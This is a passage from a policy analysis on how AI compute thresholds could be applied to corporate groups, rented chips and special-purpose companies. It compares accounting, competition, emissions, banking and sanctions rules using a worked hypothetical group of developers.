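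A count based on control depends on whether the contracts give Alder control of Birch. If the founders refused to follow Alder's instructions and a Chinese court declined to enforce the agreements, Alder's rights would not be substantive and Birch would no longer count as part of the group. A foreign regulator would have to assess that risk under Chinese law. In the meantime, it could reasonably rely on the group's accounts, because a group that includes Birch's profits in its own cannot easily deny that it controls Birch's training.

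### Funds that value their companies

The investment-entity exception produces the opposite result, because it lets a fund leave out companies that it undoubtedly controls.

In 2002, private equity firms asked the IASB to let them report the companies they controlled at fair value, roughly what a buyer would pay for them, instead of consolidating them. The IASB refused at the time, saying that consolidation should depend on control, whatever type of investor had it and however long the investor meant to stay. It saw no meaningful difference between a private equity portfolio and a conglomerate with unrelated businesses. It also warned that a large company with heavy debts might have only a small fair value, so reporting that figure alone would hide most of what the investor controlled.

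The board changed its mind in 2012, after investors in such funds argued that fair values were more useful to them. To qualify, a fund must raise money from investors and manage it for them, invest only for capital gains and income, and judge nearly all its investments by fair value. It must still consolidate subsidiaries that help it manage its investments.

This makes sense for people who want to know what their share of a fund is worth, but the board's earlier reasoning is much better for counting operations. Suppose a fund owns 70% of each of two labs, and each lab performs 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model. The group's count is 1.2 × 10^26 without the exception but zero with it, because the fund's accounts then show only the value of each stake in euros. The fund could still qualify for the exception even though the labs cooperate, because IFRS 10 lets an investment entity hold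 several companies in one industry and benefit when dealings between them raise their value.

The exception also applies only to the fund itself. If Alder is an ordinary company and controls the fund, Alder must consolidate the labs, even though the fund doesn't. The labs' operations would therefore count together if a technology company owned the fund, but not if the fund was at the top of the chain.

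## Rented computing power and special-purpose companies

The examples so far have taken for granted which company performed each operation. That is less obvious when a developer rents its chips. Suppose Cedar rents 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation for 60 days (5.184 million seconds) to train one model. By the hardware formula, the run takes

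50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

which is just above California's threshold. A finance company, Larch, owns the chips. A cloud company, Willow, leases them from Larch, keeps them running in its data centre and sells Cedar the use of them. None of the three owns shares in another, so IFRS 10 puts them in three separate groups. It doesn't determine which group's total should include the 1.04 × 10^26 operations.

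### Owner, operator or customer

If the operations counted toward the total of the chips' owner, Larch would have to publish a transparency report on a model it has never seen. Cedar could also avoid the threshold by renting half its chips from a second owner, since each owner would then count only 5.2 × 10^25 operations.

Willow is a better candidate because it has the logs, but Cedar could split the run between two cloud companies just as easily. Only a rule that assigns operations to the customer gives a total of 1.04 × 10^26 no matter how many suppliers Cedar uses.

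Existing laws also mostly regulate the customer, though they don't mention renting. California and New York regulate a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, the computing power. The definition requires both, and Willow hasn't trained a model in any ordinary sense, even if operating the chips counts as "using" them. In the EU, Cedar is the provider if it releases the model under its own name.

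Counting by owner gives even stranger results when the owner is also a developer. According to SpaceX's share-sale filing, quoted in Willison (2026), SpaceX is training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre while renting Anthropic capacity there and at the older Colossus site for $1.25 billion a month. If Anthropic trains a model on those machines, an owner-based rule would make SpaceX responsible for a competitor's model.

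### The lease test

IFRS 16, the accounting standard on leases, distinguishes a customer that has obtained the use of a particular asset from one that only buys a service. A customer with a lease records the right to use the asset and a debt for the payments it owes, while a customer buying a service generally records the cost as it receives the service.

Under the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 16 Leases*, a contract contains a lease if the customer pays to control the use of an identified asset for a period of time.

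The contract must depend on an identified asset. The asset can be named in the contract or become identifiable when the supplier makes it available. Part of an asset qualifies if it is physically distinct, like one floor of a building. A share of capacity that isn't physically distinct qualifies only if it is substantially all of the asset's capacity.

The supplier must not have a substantive right to substitute another asset. A substitution right is substantive only if the supplier can use it in practice throughout the period and would gain more from doing so than it would cost. A right to replace a broken machine doesn't count as substantive. A customer that can't readily tell whether the right is substantive must assume it isn't.

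The customer must have the right to substantially all the economic benefits from using the asset during the period. Customers usually meet this condition by having exclusive use of the asset.

Finally, the customer must have the right to direct the asset's use, which generally means being able to change how and for what purpose it is used, for example by deciding what it produces, when, where and how much. Operating and maintaining the asset usually isn't enough, even if that work is essential. If the contract or the asset's design fixes all the relevant decisions in advance, the customer can still qualify if it operates the asset or designed it in a way that fixed those decisions.

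A contract can still be a lease if it limits use to protect the supplier. Willow could prohibit Cedar from using the chips for cyberattacks, for example, and Cedar would still direct their use within that limit.

### Applying it to chips

A dedicated cluster passes the test fairly easily if, for example, Willow gives Cedar exclusive use of 50,000 specified chips for three years, replaces any that fail and lets Cedar choose what to run. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 16 Leases Illustrative Examples* reach the same result for a customer that has a specified server for three years and decides what data to store on it.

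With reserved cloud capacity, by contrast, Willow might promise Cedar the equivalent of 50,000 chips but choose the machines itself and move Cedar's work between them. In the closest official example, a customer buys capacity equal to three fibres in a fifteen-fibre cable, and the supplier decides which fibres carry the data, so the customer doesn't have a lease. It would have one if it got three specified fibres and decided what to send through them, even though the capacity would be the same.

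The difference matters for accounting because Willow keeps more freedom over its equipment under one contract than under the other. It does not affect what Cedar has trained, because the same code run on the same data produces essentially the same model on either set of machines.

The result could also depend on how many large clusters Willow has. If only one could handle Cedar's run, the contract might identify that cluster without naming it. If Willow had ten and could move the work cheaply, its right to substitute another cluster would probably be substantive.

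Accountants also have to decide whether the asset is a single chip or the whole cluster. *Insights into IFRS 16*, by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, gives an example about electric buses. Each battery powers one bus and each bus runs independently, so the customer assesses every battery separately. Chips that process users' queries independently may be similar to these batteries, but chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so the cluster is probably the better unit to assess.

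Buying a model's output through an interface is much less like a lease. In the IFRS Foundation's example of a three-year contract for shirts, the customer specifies the type, quality and quantity, but the manufacturer runs the factory and can fill other orders. Cedar is in a similar position to the shirt customer if it sends questions to Willow's model and receives answers.

| What Cedar buys | Closest official example | Lease? | Who decides what to train? |
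|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use of specified chips | A specified server | Yes | Cedar |
| Capacity on any suitable chips | Capacity in a cable | No | Cedar |
| A model trained to a fixed specification | Cargo on a fixed voyage | No | Cedar, before training starts |
| Answers from an existing model | Shirts from a factory | No | Willow |

Buying answers can still affect a later count. If Cedar trains a new model on the answers, the European Commission's rule on private synthetic data would add the operations that generated them to the new model's total. Under the lease test, those operations would stay with Willow because Willow ran the model that produced the answers.

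### The right to direct use

The lease test is therefore a poor rule for compute, but its last step is useful. A law could assign training operations to whichever company has the right to decide what the chips train, whether or not it has exclusive use of particular machines. This works better than IFRS 10 for rented chips because Cedar can decide what the chips train without having any power over Willow's board.

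IFRS 10 is still needed when several companies in a group rent chips. Suppose Alder rents 30,000 chips from Willow, Alder's subsidiary Birch rents 20,000 from another cloud company, and both train the same model for 60 days at the same speed and utilisation as before. If operations are assigned to the company with the right to direct the chips' use, Alder has about 6.2 × 10^25 and Birch 4.1 × 10^25. Because Alder controls Birch, a group rule can then add the two, giving 1.04 × 10^26. In the earlier formula, c(e, m) would be the operations on model m that company e had the right to direct, and IFRS 10 would determine which companies to include in G.

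A rule for counting training compute should omit IFRS 16's requirement that the customer obtain substantially all the economic benefits from using the asset. Under IFRS 16, a customer can obtain those benefits by subletting the asset, so Cedar could have a lease of all 50,000 chips while another developer used 20,000 of them. The operations on those 20,000 chips should count toward the other developer's model.

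Lawmakers would also have to change the treatment of decisions made in advance. Under IFRS 16, a customer doesn't gain the right to direct an asset's use just by specifying its output before the period of use. A developer makes many of its most important decisions before training starts, including the model's size, the data and the length of the run. If Cedar gives Willow a complete specification and Willow carries it out, Cedar is like the customer whose cargo travels on a fixed voyage. The IFRS Foundation concludes that this customer doesn't direct the ship's use.

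A fix could follow the official example of a solar farm. The customer in that example has the right to direct the farm because it designed the farm, and the design determined when and how much electricity the farm would produce. Cedar designed the training run and not the chips, but a compute law could treat designing the run as enough. The EU's rule on commissioned models has a similar result.

Joint ventures remain a problem for a control count. IFRS 16 treats a joint arrangement as the customer when it signs a contract itself or someone signs on its behalf. So if Alder and Cedar's joint venture, Rowan, rents the chips, the operations belong to Rowan, and the count still leaves them out of both owners' totals.

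### Short contracts

A company can choose to leave a lease of twelve months or less off its balance sheet, but Cedar's run takes only 60 days.

The contracts between SpaceX and Anthropic show how a long arrangement might qualify. They run until May 2029, but either company can end them with 90 days' notice. Under IFRS 16, a lease stops being enforceable once each side can end it without the other's permission and with no more than an insignificant penalty. If these contracts contain leases and ending them would cost both companies little, the enforceable period might be as short as 90 days. Accountants would also have to consider wider costs, such as the cost of finding other chips. Both companies use American accounting rules, so this only illustrates how IFRS 16 might apply.

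Anthropic's newer contracts are closer to the dedicated-cluster case. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes a strategy of leasing chips directly and placing them in dedicated facilities that other companies operate for Anthropic. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started yet and had about $265.6 billion in minimum purchase commitments. If Anthropic moved a training run from a cloud service to one of these facilities, the accounting could change even though the run stayed the same.

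### Companies that votes don't govern

The owner of rented chips may be a company with almost nothing to decide. Accountants call a company a structured entity if it is designed so that votes aren't the main factor in who controls it. Many of the special-purpose companies mentioned earlier are structured entities. In one that owns chips, contracts might fix what the company buys, who uses the chips and where the rent goes.

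Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes how special-purpose companies finance AI computing power. Investors lend money to a company that owns the chips or the data centre, and the AI developer's rent repays the debt. Google or Broadcom agrees to absorb some of the losses if the developer or the data-centre company stops paying. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors, reports that one special-purpose company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

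To apply IFRS 10 to a structured entity, an accountant has to find the decisions that matter most to its returns, and these may arise only when something goes wrong. If a tenant pays a fixed rent for most of the chips' useful life, the most important decision may be what to do with the chips after a missed payment. A guarantor with the right to make that decision might control the entity. If it did, a rule that assigned training compute to the chips' owner and used IFRS 10 to define the owner's group would make the guarantor count all the training on those chips, even while the tenant was paying its rent and choosing every run.

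### Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is the best-known example of this kind of financing. Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80% of a joint venture that develops and owns the campus. Meta owns the other 20% and manages construction and the property. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the structure keeps the debt off Meta's books and that a guarantee from Meta set off a bidding war among lenders.

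The accounts Meta published for the first quarter of 2026 give the main terms:

| Item | Amount or term |
|---|---|
| Estimated development cost | About $27 billion |
| Start of Meta's leases | 2029 |
| Initial length of each lease | 4 years |
| Maximum length with renewals | 20 years |
| Initial lease commitment | About $12.3 billion |
| Value covered by Meta's guarantee | About $28 billion, falling over time |
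| Value of Meta's stake in its accounts | $2.37 billion |
| Meta's maximum exposure to loss | $45.99 billion |

If Meta leaves and certain conditions are met, it must pay the difference between a property's market value and the guaranteed value. Meta considered such a payment unlikely and recorded no debt for it. It treats the venture as a variable interest entity under US GAAP and accounts for its stake using the equity method.

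Meta doesn't consolidate the venture because it concluded that the most important decisions concern remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. Meta doesn't have the power to direct those decisions. It acknowledged that reaching this conclusion took significant judgement.

The four-year leases support that conclusion, since the venture may need new tenants as early as 2033. But Meta is building and managing the campus, will rent it, and has guaranteed an amount close to its development cost. Under IFRS 10, exposure this large would be a reason to check carefully whether Meta has power over the venture, though it wouldn't prove that it does. An accountant using IFRS 10 could reasonably reach Meta's answer if Blue Owl's funds control the remarketing.

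The length of the leases would need a separate judgement under IFRS 16. If a guarantee gives the landlord substantially the same minimum or fixed return whether or not the tenant renews, the tenant must assume that it will renew. It isn't clear that Meta's guarantee would meet this test, because it applies only under certain conditions and declines over time. At the average rent of the first four years, twenty years of rent would total about $62 billion before discounting, five times the amount Meta disclosed.

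*The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), an opinion piece in The Straits Times, compares Hyperion to the hidden risks that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. That is a reasonable concern for Meta's lenders and shareholders, though Meta discloses the exposure in its notes. Meta has since announced a similar venture in El Paso, in which BlackRock's funds will own 80%.

The accounting treatment should not affect how compute is counted. Suppose Meta performs Cedar's 1.04 × 10^26 operations at Hyperion. If the law assigned them to the venture that owns the campus, Meta would count none of them under the control approach and 2.1 × 10^25 under the equity-share approach. If the law assigned them to the company that directs the training, Meta would count all of them, whether or not it consolidated the venture.

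### How companies respond to an accounting line

The American energy company Enron is the most notorious case of using special-purpose companies to hide debt. Under American accounting practice in the 1990s, a sponsor could leave such a company out of its accounts if, among other conditions, an independent investor provided equity worth at least 3% of the company's assets. In 1997 Enron set up a special-purpose company called Chewco to buy a pension fund's half of an investment partnership for $383 million, 3% of which is about $11.5 million.

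An investigation commissioned by Enron's board and led by William Powers later found that Chewco's supposed outside equity was mostly borrowed from Barclays, with $6.6 million of cash collateral securing the borrowing. Chewco therefore didn't have enough independent money at risk. When Enron corrected its accounts in 2001, consolidating Chewco and the partnership added $628 million to its debt for 2000 and cut that year's profit by $91 million.

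The Enron case shows how far one company went to meet a percentage threshold, and how hard this was for outsiders to see, but it can't show how common such behaviour is. Studies of leases are more useful for that because they cover many ordinary companies.

Under the American lease rules of 1976, a customer had to record a lease on its balance sheet if it met any of several tests, including whether the present value of the payments was at least 90% of the asset's value. Under that test, a lease of a $100 million asset had to be recorded as debt if the payments were worth $91 million, but could be left to the notes if they were worth $89 million. In a study published in 1988, Eugene Imhoff and Jacob Thomas compared companies' financing before and after the rules took effect. They found that companies had moved from leases that had to be on the balance sheet to leases that could stay off it,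 and to other kinds of financing.

In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission estimated from a sample of 200 companies that American public companies had about $1.25 trillion of future lease payments off their balance sheets. This figure doesn't measure how much of that resulted from avoidance, since a shop may want a short lease because it might move. Imhoff and Thomas's comparison over time is better evidence that companies were responding to the rule.

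IFRS 16 removed the distinction between operating and finance leases for customers in 2019. They now record nearly all leases, so the distinction that matters to them is between a lease and a service. A compute law that adopted the whole lease test would also give companies a reason to arrange their contracts as services. Willow could help Cedar do this by adding a genuine right for Willow to move Cedar's work between clusters, which would probably cost little if Willow had plenty of spare chips.

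The evidence is weaker that independent developers would split a training run between them to avoid a duty. Splitting a run usually requires a company to give a competitor its model, which rewording a lease does not. Frontier developers are also far fewer than companies with leases, so regulators can watch them more easily. But Enron and the lease studies suggest that lawmakers should expect companies to make an easy change to a contract if it removes a burdensome duty.

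### Identifying cloud customers

A rule that assigns computing power to whoever directs its use needs evidence of who ran which workloads, and cloud companies have much of it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal would also have required them to report when foreign customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on a January 2021 executive order, and the reporting requirement on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked.

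The proposal would have covered only foreign customers, so it would have provided no information about an American developer renting from an American cloud company. A California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have gone further by requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one.

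That bill defined a large cluster as one with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. Cedar's 50,000 chips have a combined peak of 5 × 10^19, half that, yet they can pass 10^26 operations in 60 days. If Willow kept them as a separate cluster, the bill wouldn't have required Willow to identify Cedar. A duty to identify customers based on the operations they could perform under their contracts would fit a training threshold better than one based on the cluster's speed.

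Even a good rental record wouldn't establish how many operations went into one model. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The research share includes experiments as well as final training runs. A cloud company can log the chips and hours, but it may need the customer to tell it which model they were for.

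Contracts signed in advance are even less informative. Meta has agreed to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years, but the amount may fall if the supplier sells the capacity to other customers, so the contract doesn't show who will eventually use the chips.

A regulator would also have to combine reports from different suppliers. If Cedar rents 25,000 chips from each of two cloud companies, each company sees 5.2 × 10^25 operations. The regulator can add the two figures if both reports name Cedar and the same model. If Alder rents from one supplier and Birch from the other, the regulator also needs to know that Alder controls Birch. The Commerce Department's proposal would have helped somewhat by requiring cloud companies to identify each foreign customer's beneficial owners, including anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it.

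These duties may cover less of the industry as developers lease chips directly. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. A landlord that supplies only a building and electricity may never see the training logs, so a regulator would have to get them from the developer or the company that operates the chips.

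## Other legal rules for counting a group, compared on one example

A regulator with complete records of who directed which operations would still need a rule for adding them up, and lawmakers could borrow one from outside accounting. Existing rules differ most over a company that two owners share equally. Depending on the law, each owner counts all of the company, half of it or none of it.

### Small companies in the EU

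The EU AI Act now includes a rule for adding up groups, but it applies to company size, not training compute. The July 2026 amendments define small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps, the next size up, by reference to existing European Commission recommendations (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to the recitals, companies that outgrow SME status face similar administrative burdens, so some of the Act's relief for small companies should extend to them.

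Under Recommendation 2003/361/EC, an SME has fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of at most €50 million or total assets of at most €43 million. For a small mid-cap, the limits are 750 staff, €150 million and €129 million. A group rule stops a subsidiary of a large company from claiming help meant for small independent firms.

Two companies are "linked" if one has most of the votes in the other, can appoint most of its board, or has a dominant influence over it by contract. Each then adds all of the other's staff, turnover and assets to its own. Companies that aren't linked are "partners" if one owns at least 25% of the other, and each adds the other's figures in proportion to the stake. If the stake is smaller, neither company adds any of the other's figures.

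The recommendation also links companies controlled by the same person, such as a founder, if they operate in the same market or in neighbouring ones. Ash's two AI developers would therefore count together, but a restaurant that Ash also owned would not. In the HaTeFo case (2014), the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to several people who coordinate their influence, even without a formal agreement.

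The main weakness is the 25% cutoff, because an investor with 24.9% counts nothing. The rule is also slow, since a company generally changes size class only after passing a limit in two consecutive years. This protects a small firm from losing its status after one good year, but a developer could complete several training runs in that time.

### A single undertaking

EU competition law prohibits price-fixing and the abuse of market power by an "undertaking", which can consist of several companies. A subsidiary belongs to its parent's undertaking if it essentially follows the parent's instructions instead of deciding its own conduct on the market. The European Commission can then fine the parent for the subsidiary's infringement, up to 10% of the whole undertaking's turnover.

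If a parent owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary, the Court of Justice presumes that the parent has decisive influence over it. The parent can try to prove otherwise but rarely succeeds. For a smaller stake, the Commission has to show that the parent used its influence. Under IFRS 10, by contrast, power counts even if its holder never uses it.

A company can also keep its influence over another after losing its majority stake. Goldman Sachs had controlled the cable maker Prysmian through its funds, but its stake fell below half after Prysmian listed its shares in 2007. In 2021 the Court upheld a decision that made Goldman Sachs jointly liable for a €37.3 million fine, partly for the period after the listing. The Court had already accepted in 2013, in cases about a joint venture between Dow and DuPont, that two parents with 50% each could both be liable for their venture's conduct.

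In Sumal (2021), the Court limited the concept of an undertaking by holding that somebody harmed by a parent's infringement can sue a subsidiary only if the subsidiary's business is connected with the infringement. A conglomerate can therefore contain several undertakings. A compute law could include a similar limit, so that a group's railway business would not be responsible for the group's language model.

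Authorities usually decide who belongs to an undertaking long after the conduct in question. The Commission, for example, fined Prysmian in 2014 for conduct that had ended in 2009. The amended AI Act uses "undertaking" to determine who supervises an AI system, which the AI Office can work out gradually. But a developer with two weeks to report a model can't wait for an investigation.

### Greenhouse gas emissions

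The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of standards for measuring emissions, may be a closer model than financial accounting. Emissions, like training operations, are physical quantities. The protocol's Corporate Standard lets a company choose one of three approaches, which it must then use throughout its group:

- Equity share: it counts each operation's emissions in proportion to its economic interest.
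- Financial control: it counts all emissions from operations whose financial and operating policies it can direct for its own economic benefit. It counts a joint venture in proportion to its share if the partners have joint financial control.
- Operational control: it counts all emissions where it has full authority to introduce and carry out operating policies, and none elsewhere, whatever it owns.

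Operational control doesn't require authority over every decision. According to the standard, a large investment will probably need all the partners' approval, even if one of them runs the site. If Alder runs training at the joint venture Rowan and sets its security rules, Alder could have operational control even though the other owner can veto chip purchases.

The protocol's weakness is that it lets each company choose its approach. A company can pick whichever gives the lowest total, and two owners of the same plant can choose differently, so that both count it in full or neither does. The protocol partly compensates with a separate category, scope 3, which includes emissions from investments that the company left out of its main total. A compute law would have to impose one approach on all developers, though it could also require them to list the operations they left out.

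### Bank supervision

Bank supervisors look at whole groups because losses in one company can bring down the others. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which regulators closed in 1991, had split its business between Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and no single supervisor was responsible for all of it. In 1992, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, recommended that each international banking group have one home authority that supervises it on a consolidated basis.

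In the EU, Regulation 575/2013 requires a banking group to include its banking and other financial subsidiaries in full. If the group manages a financial company jointly with outsiders, and the owners' liability is limited to their shares, the group includes only its proportional share of that company. For most other large stakes, the supervisor decides whether and how to include the company. A supervisor can also require a bank to include a company that the bank would probably rescue even without a contractual duty to do so. Banks rescued some of their special-purpose companies in this way during the financial crisis.

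The US Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 sets a lower threshold. A company controls a bank if it has at least 25% of any class of voting shares, and the Federal Reserve can find control below that level. Congress had reason to set a broad test because the Act is partly meant to keep banking separate from commerce. But two or three shareholders can each control the same bank under this test, which would cause double counting if each had to include the bank's operations in its own total.

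Banks generally have to meet capital requirements individually as well as at group level. A compute law could copy this by making a parent responsible for the group without releasing the subsidiary that trains the model from its own obligations. Bank supervisors' discretion would be harder to copy because it depends on frequent reports and staff who know each bank well, and AI regulators have much less of either.

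### The American 50% rules

The simplest rule comes from sanctions. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) blocks the property of listed people and companies, and Americans generally can't deal with them. According to OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), this extends to any company in which blocked persons own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. OFAC adds different owners' stakes together, so a company would also be blocked if two unrelated blocked persons each owned 25% of it.

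OFAC doesn't multiply percentages along a chain. In the earlier pyramid of 51% stakes, blocking Alder would also block Birch, Hazel and Maple, although Alder's economic interest in Maple is only 13.3%. In a chain of 30% stakes, Alder's ownership would not cause any of the three to be blocked.

The rule passes a status from owners to the companies they own, whereas a compute rule adds up operations. Lawmakers could still borrow the idea of combining owners' stakes. The law could treat a company as a frontier developer if frontier developers together owned at least half of it. Three such developers then couldn't keep a joint venture outside the law by taking a third each. This approach wouldn't help if none of the three had already crossed the threshold.

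An owner can get around a 50% rule by holding only 49%, or by hiding the rest of its stake. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes how OFAC has responded. In June 2025, OFAC announced a penalty of about $216 million against GVA Capital, a venture capital firm that had managed investments for Suleiman Kerimov, a sanctioned Russian businessman. GVA had legal advice that the investing company wasn't blocked, because no blocked person owned half of it. OFAC replied that GVA's managers knew from their own dealings that Kerimov still had an interest in the investment.

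In its March 2026 guidance, OFAC tells companies to look past legal form to practical realities. Warning signs include a transfer to a relative, an unnecessarily complex structure and a sale around the time OFAC blocks the seller. This makes the rule harder to evade but removes some of the certainty that a fixed percentage was supposed to provide.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a similar rule for exports, the Affiliates Rule. Under the rule, companies at least 50% owned by businesses on the BIS Entity List automatically face the same restrictions as those businesses (BIS, 2025). BIS published the rule in September 2025 and suspended it for a year from 10 November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, so the rule wasn't in force in early December 2026.

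The export rule's treatment of missing information is still worth borrowing. International Trade Insights (2025) explains that an exporter who knows a customer has a listed owner, but can't find out how much that owner holds, must get a licence. This gives the exporter a reason to find the information, whereas under IFRS 10 missing information makes a group smaller.

### Customers with a foreign parent

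A newer American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies group membership directly to rented computing power. It took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

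The rule measures computing capacity, not operations performed. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

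Morrison Foerster adds that the limit applies to a single data centre or across "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources and balance work as one system. This seems to let a customer stay under the limit by spreading smaller amounts over unconnected sites, although a large training run usually needs its chips closely connected. Data centres also have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, so some cloud companies will collect ownership information that a compute law could use.

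### Alder's group under each rule

Suppose five companies work on one model, and nobody else's operations count. Alder performs 4 × 10^25 operations. Birch, which Alder owns outright, performs 3 × 10^25, and Hazel, a 60% subsidiary, performs 2 × 10^25. Rowan, a 50:50 joint venture between Alder and an outside company, also performs 2 × 10^25. Cedar, in which Alder has 27% of the shares and votes but no control, performs 4 × 10^25.

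The table shows how many operations Alder would count under each rule. The terms in each sum are in the order Alder, Birch, Hazel, Rowan, Cedar.

| Rule | Calculation (× 10^25) | Total (× 10^26) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 4 | 0.40 | No |
| Control count | 4 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 | 0.90 | No |
| Operational control, other owner runs Rowan | 4 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 | 0.90 | No |
| Financial control, Greenhouse Gas Protocol | 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 | 1.00 | No |
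| Equity share | 4 + 3 + 1.2 + 1 + 1.08 | 1.028 | Yes |
| 50% ownership | 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 0 | 1.10 | Yes |
| Operational control, Alder runs Rowan | 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 0 | 1.10 | Yes |
| Control plus proportional partners, EU company size | 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1.08 | 1.108 | Yes |
| 25% of votes, US banks | 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 4 | 1.50 | Yes |
| Project count | 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 4 | 1.50 | Yes |

Alder and its two subsidiaries account for 9 × 10^25 operations, so the result depends almost entirely on Rowan and Cedar. Counting half of Rowan brings the total to exactly 10^26, but California's law applies only above that number. The equity-share count leaves out 0.8 × 10^25 of Hazel's operations but adds more than that from Rowan and Cedar.

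Two of the regimes don't give a single answer. The undertaking would almost certainly include Alder and Birch, and would include Hazel if Alder actually directs it. It might also include Rowan, depending on Alder's influence there, so the total could be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.10. The EU's bank rules would give 1.00 if the supervisor left Cedar out and 1.108 if it included Cedar proportionally.

The EU company-size rule also counts Alder's operations toward the companies connected to it. Birch and Hazel are linked to Alder, so each would have the same total of 1.108 × 10^26 and exceed the threshold itself. Cedar would count its own operations plus 27% of the 9 × 10^25 performed by Alder and its subsidiaries, for a total of about 6.4 × 10^25. Counting this way makes sense for deciding which companies need financial help, but in a compute law it would give three companies in one group the same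 duties, unless the law let the parent comply for all of them.

### Getting back under the threshold

Small changes in ownership or management would be enough to reverse most of the results above 10^26:

| Rule | Change | New total (× 10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share | Alder sells 7% of Cedar, keeping 20% | 1.00 |
| 50% ownership | Alder sells one share in Rowan | 0.90 |
| Operational control | The other owner takes over running Rowan | 0.90 |
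| Control plus proportional partners | Alder sells just over 2% of Cedar | 1.00 |
| Project count | Alder sells any of these stakes | 1.50 |

The American bank test is harder to avoid. If Alder sold 2.1% of Cedar, Cedar would drop out of the count, but Alder would still have 1.1 × 10^26, so it would also have to cut its stake in Rowan to below 25%. The control count is already below the threshold, but a group that exceeded it would usually have to give up real power over a subsidiary to get back under. That is a greater sacrifice than selling a few shares, although the subsidiary's new owner might agree to follow the same training plan.

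Fixed percentages give the most certainty in advance, because a lawyer with an accurate share register can apply them quickly. IFRS 10 is nearly as clear for wholly owned subsidiaries but much less clear for large minority stakes. The undertaking rule is the least predictable. A project count needs no judgement about ownership, but the companies have to know which work belongs to the project. This is fairly easy for a planned joint run but can be very hard when a model has a long history of merged weights and synthetic data.

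Data is easier to collect under the control count because it includes only companies that Alder can order to hand over their logs. An equity-share rule makes Alder report a share of Cedar's operations, but 27% of the votes doesn't entitle Alder to Cedar's training records. The problem is worse under a project count because it includes all 4 × 10^25 of Cedar's operations.

A law also needs to identify someone who can make the model safer. Equity share does this poorly, since Cedar's compute can push Alder over the threshold even if Alder can't require safety tests at Cedar. A 50% rule makes Alder responsible for Rowan, where it has a veto but can't act alone. Operational control is better because it depends on who can introduce policies, provided that the law applies it to training and not to running the building. The project count establishes that someone should have duties for a model trained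 with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but not whether that is Alder, Cedar, Rowan or all five companies.

### Separating the total from the responsible company

A law could use a project count to decide whether a model is covered and a control test to decide who must comply. The count would include all the operations that went into the model, whoever performed them. The duties would then fall on the company that directed the training and on any parent that controls that company.

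In the example, the total is 1.5 × 10^26 operations, so the model is covered. If Alder planned the training and decided what the other companies would do, Alder is responsible for testing and reporting. Rowan and Cedar must supply their figures but don't each have to publish a safety framework. If Cedar directed the project, Cedar is responsible, even though Alder and its subsidiaries performed more than twice as many operations. If Alder and Cedar had to agree on every important decision, both are responsible until they name a coordinator.

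Mistakes about control do less harm under the combined rule. If a control count wrongly leaves out a subsidiary, a model can fall below the threshold, and then nobody has any duties. Under the combined rule, the same mistake might put the duties on the wrong company, but the model would still be covered and a regulator would still have a report to question.

The EU's rules can leave nobody responsible when Birch's further training takes Alder's model just over the threshold. The law could close this gap by treating a subsidiary's further training of its parent's model as work on the parent's behalf, which would make Alder responsible for the finished model. A modifier unrelated to Alder would still benefit from the one-third test.

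In practice, the responsible company may be unable to calculate the total. Alder can't force Cedar to open its logs after training has finished. The law could require each contributor to pass on a compute figure with its weights or data. It could also borrow from the export rule and presume that a model is covered if its developer can't account for a substantial contribution. But that presumption would be harsh on a startup using an open model whose creator never published a figure, so it should probably apply only between companies that planned the work together or belong to the same group.

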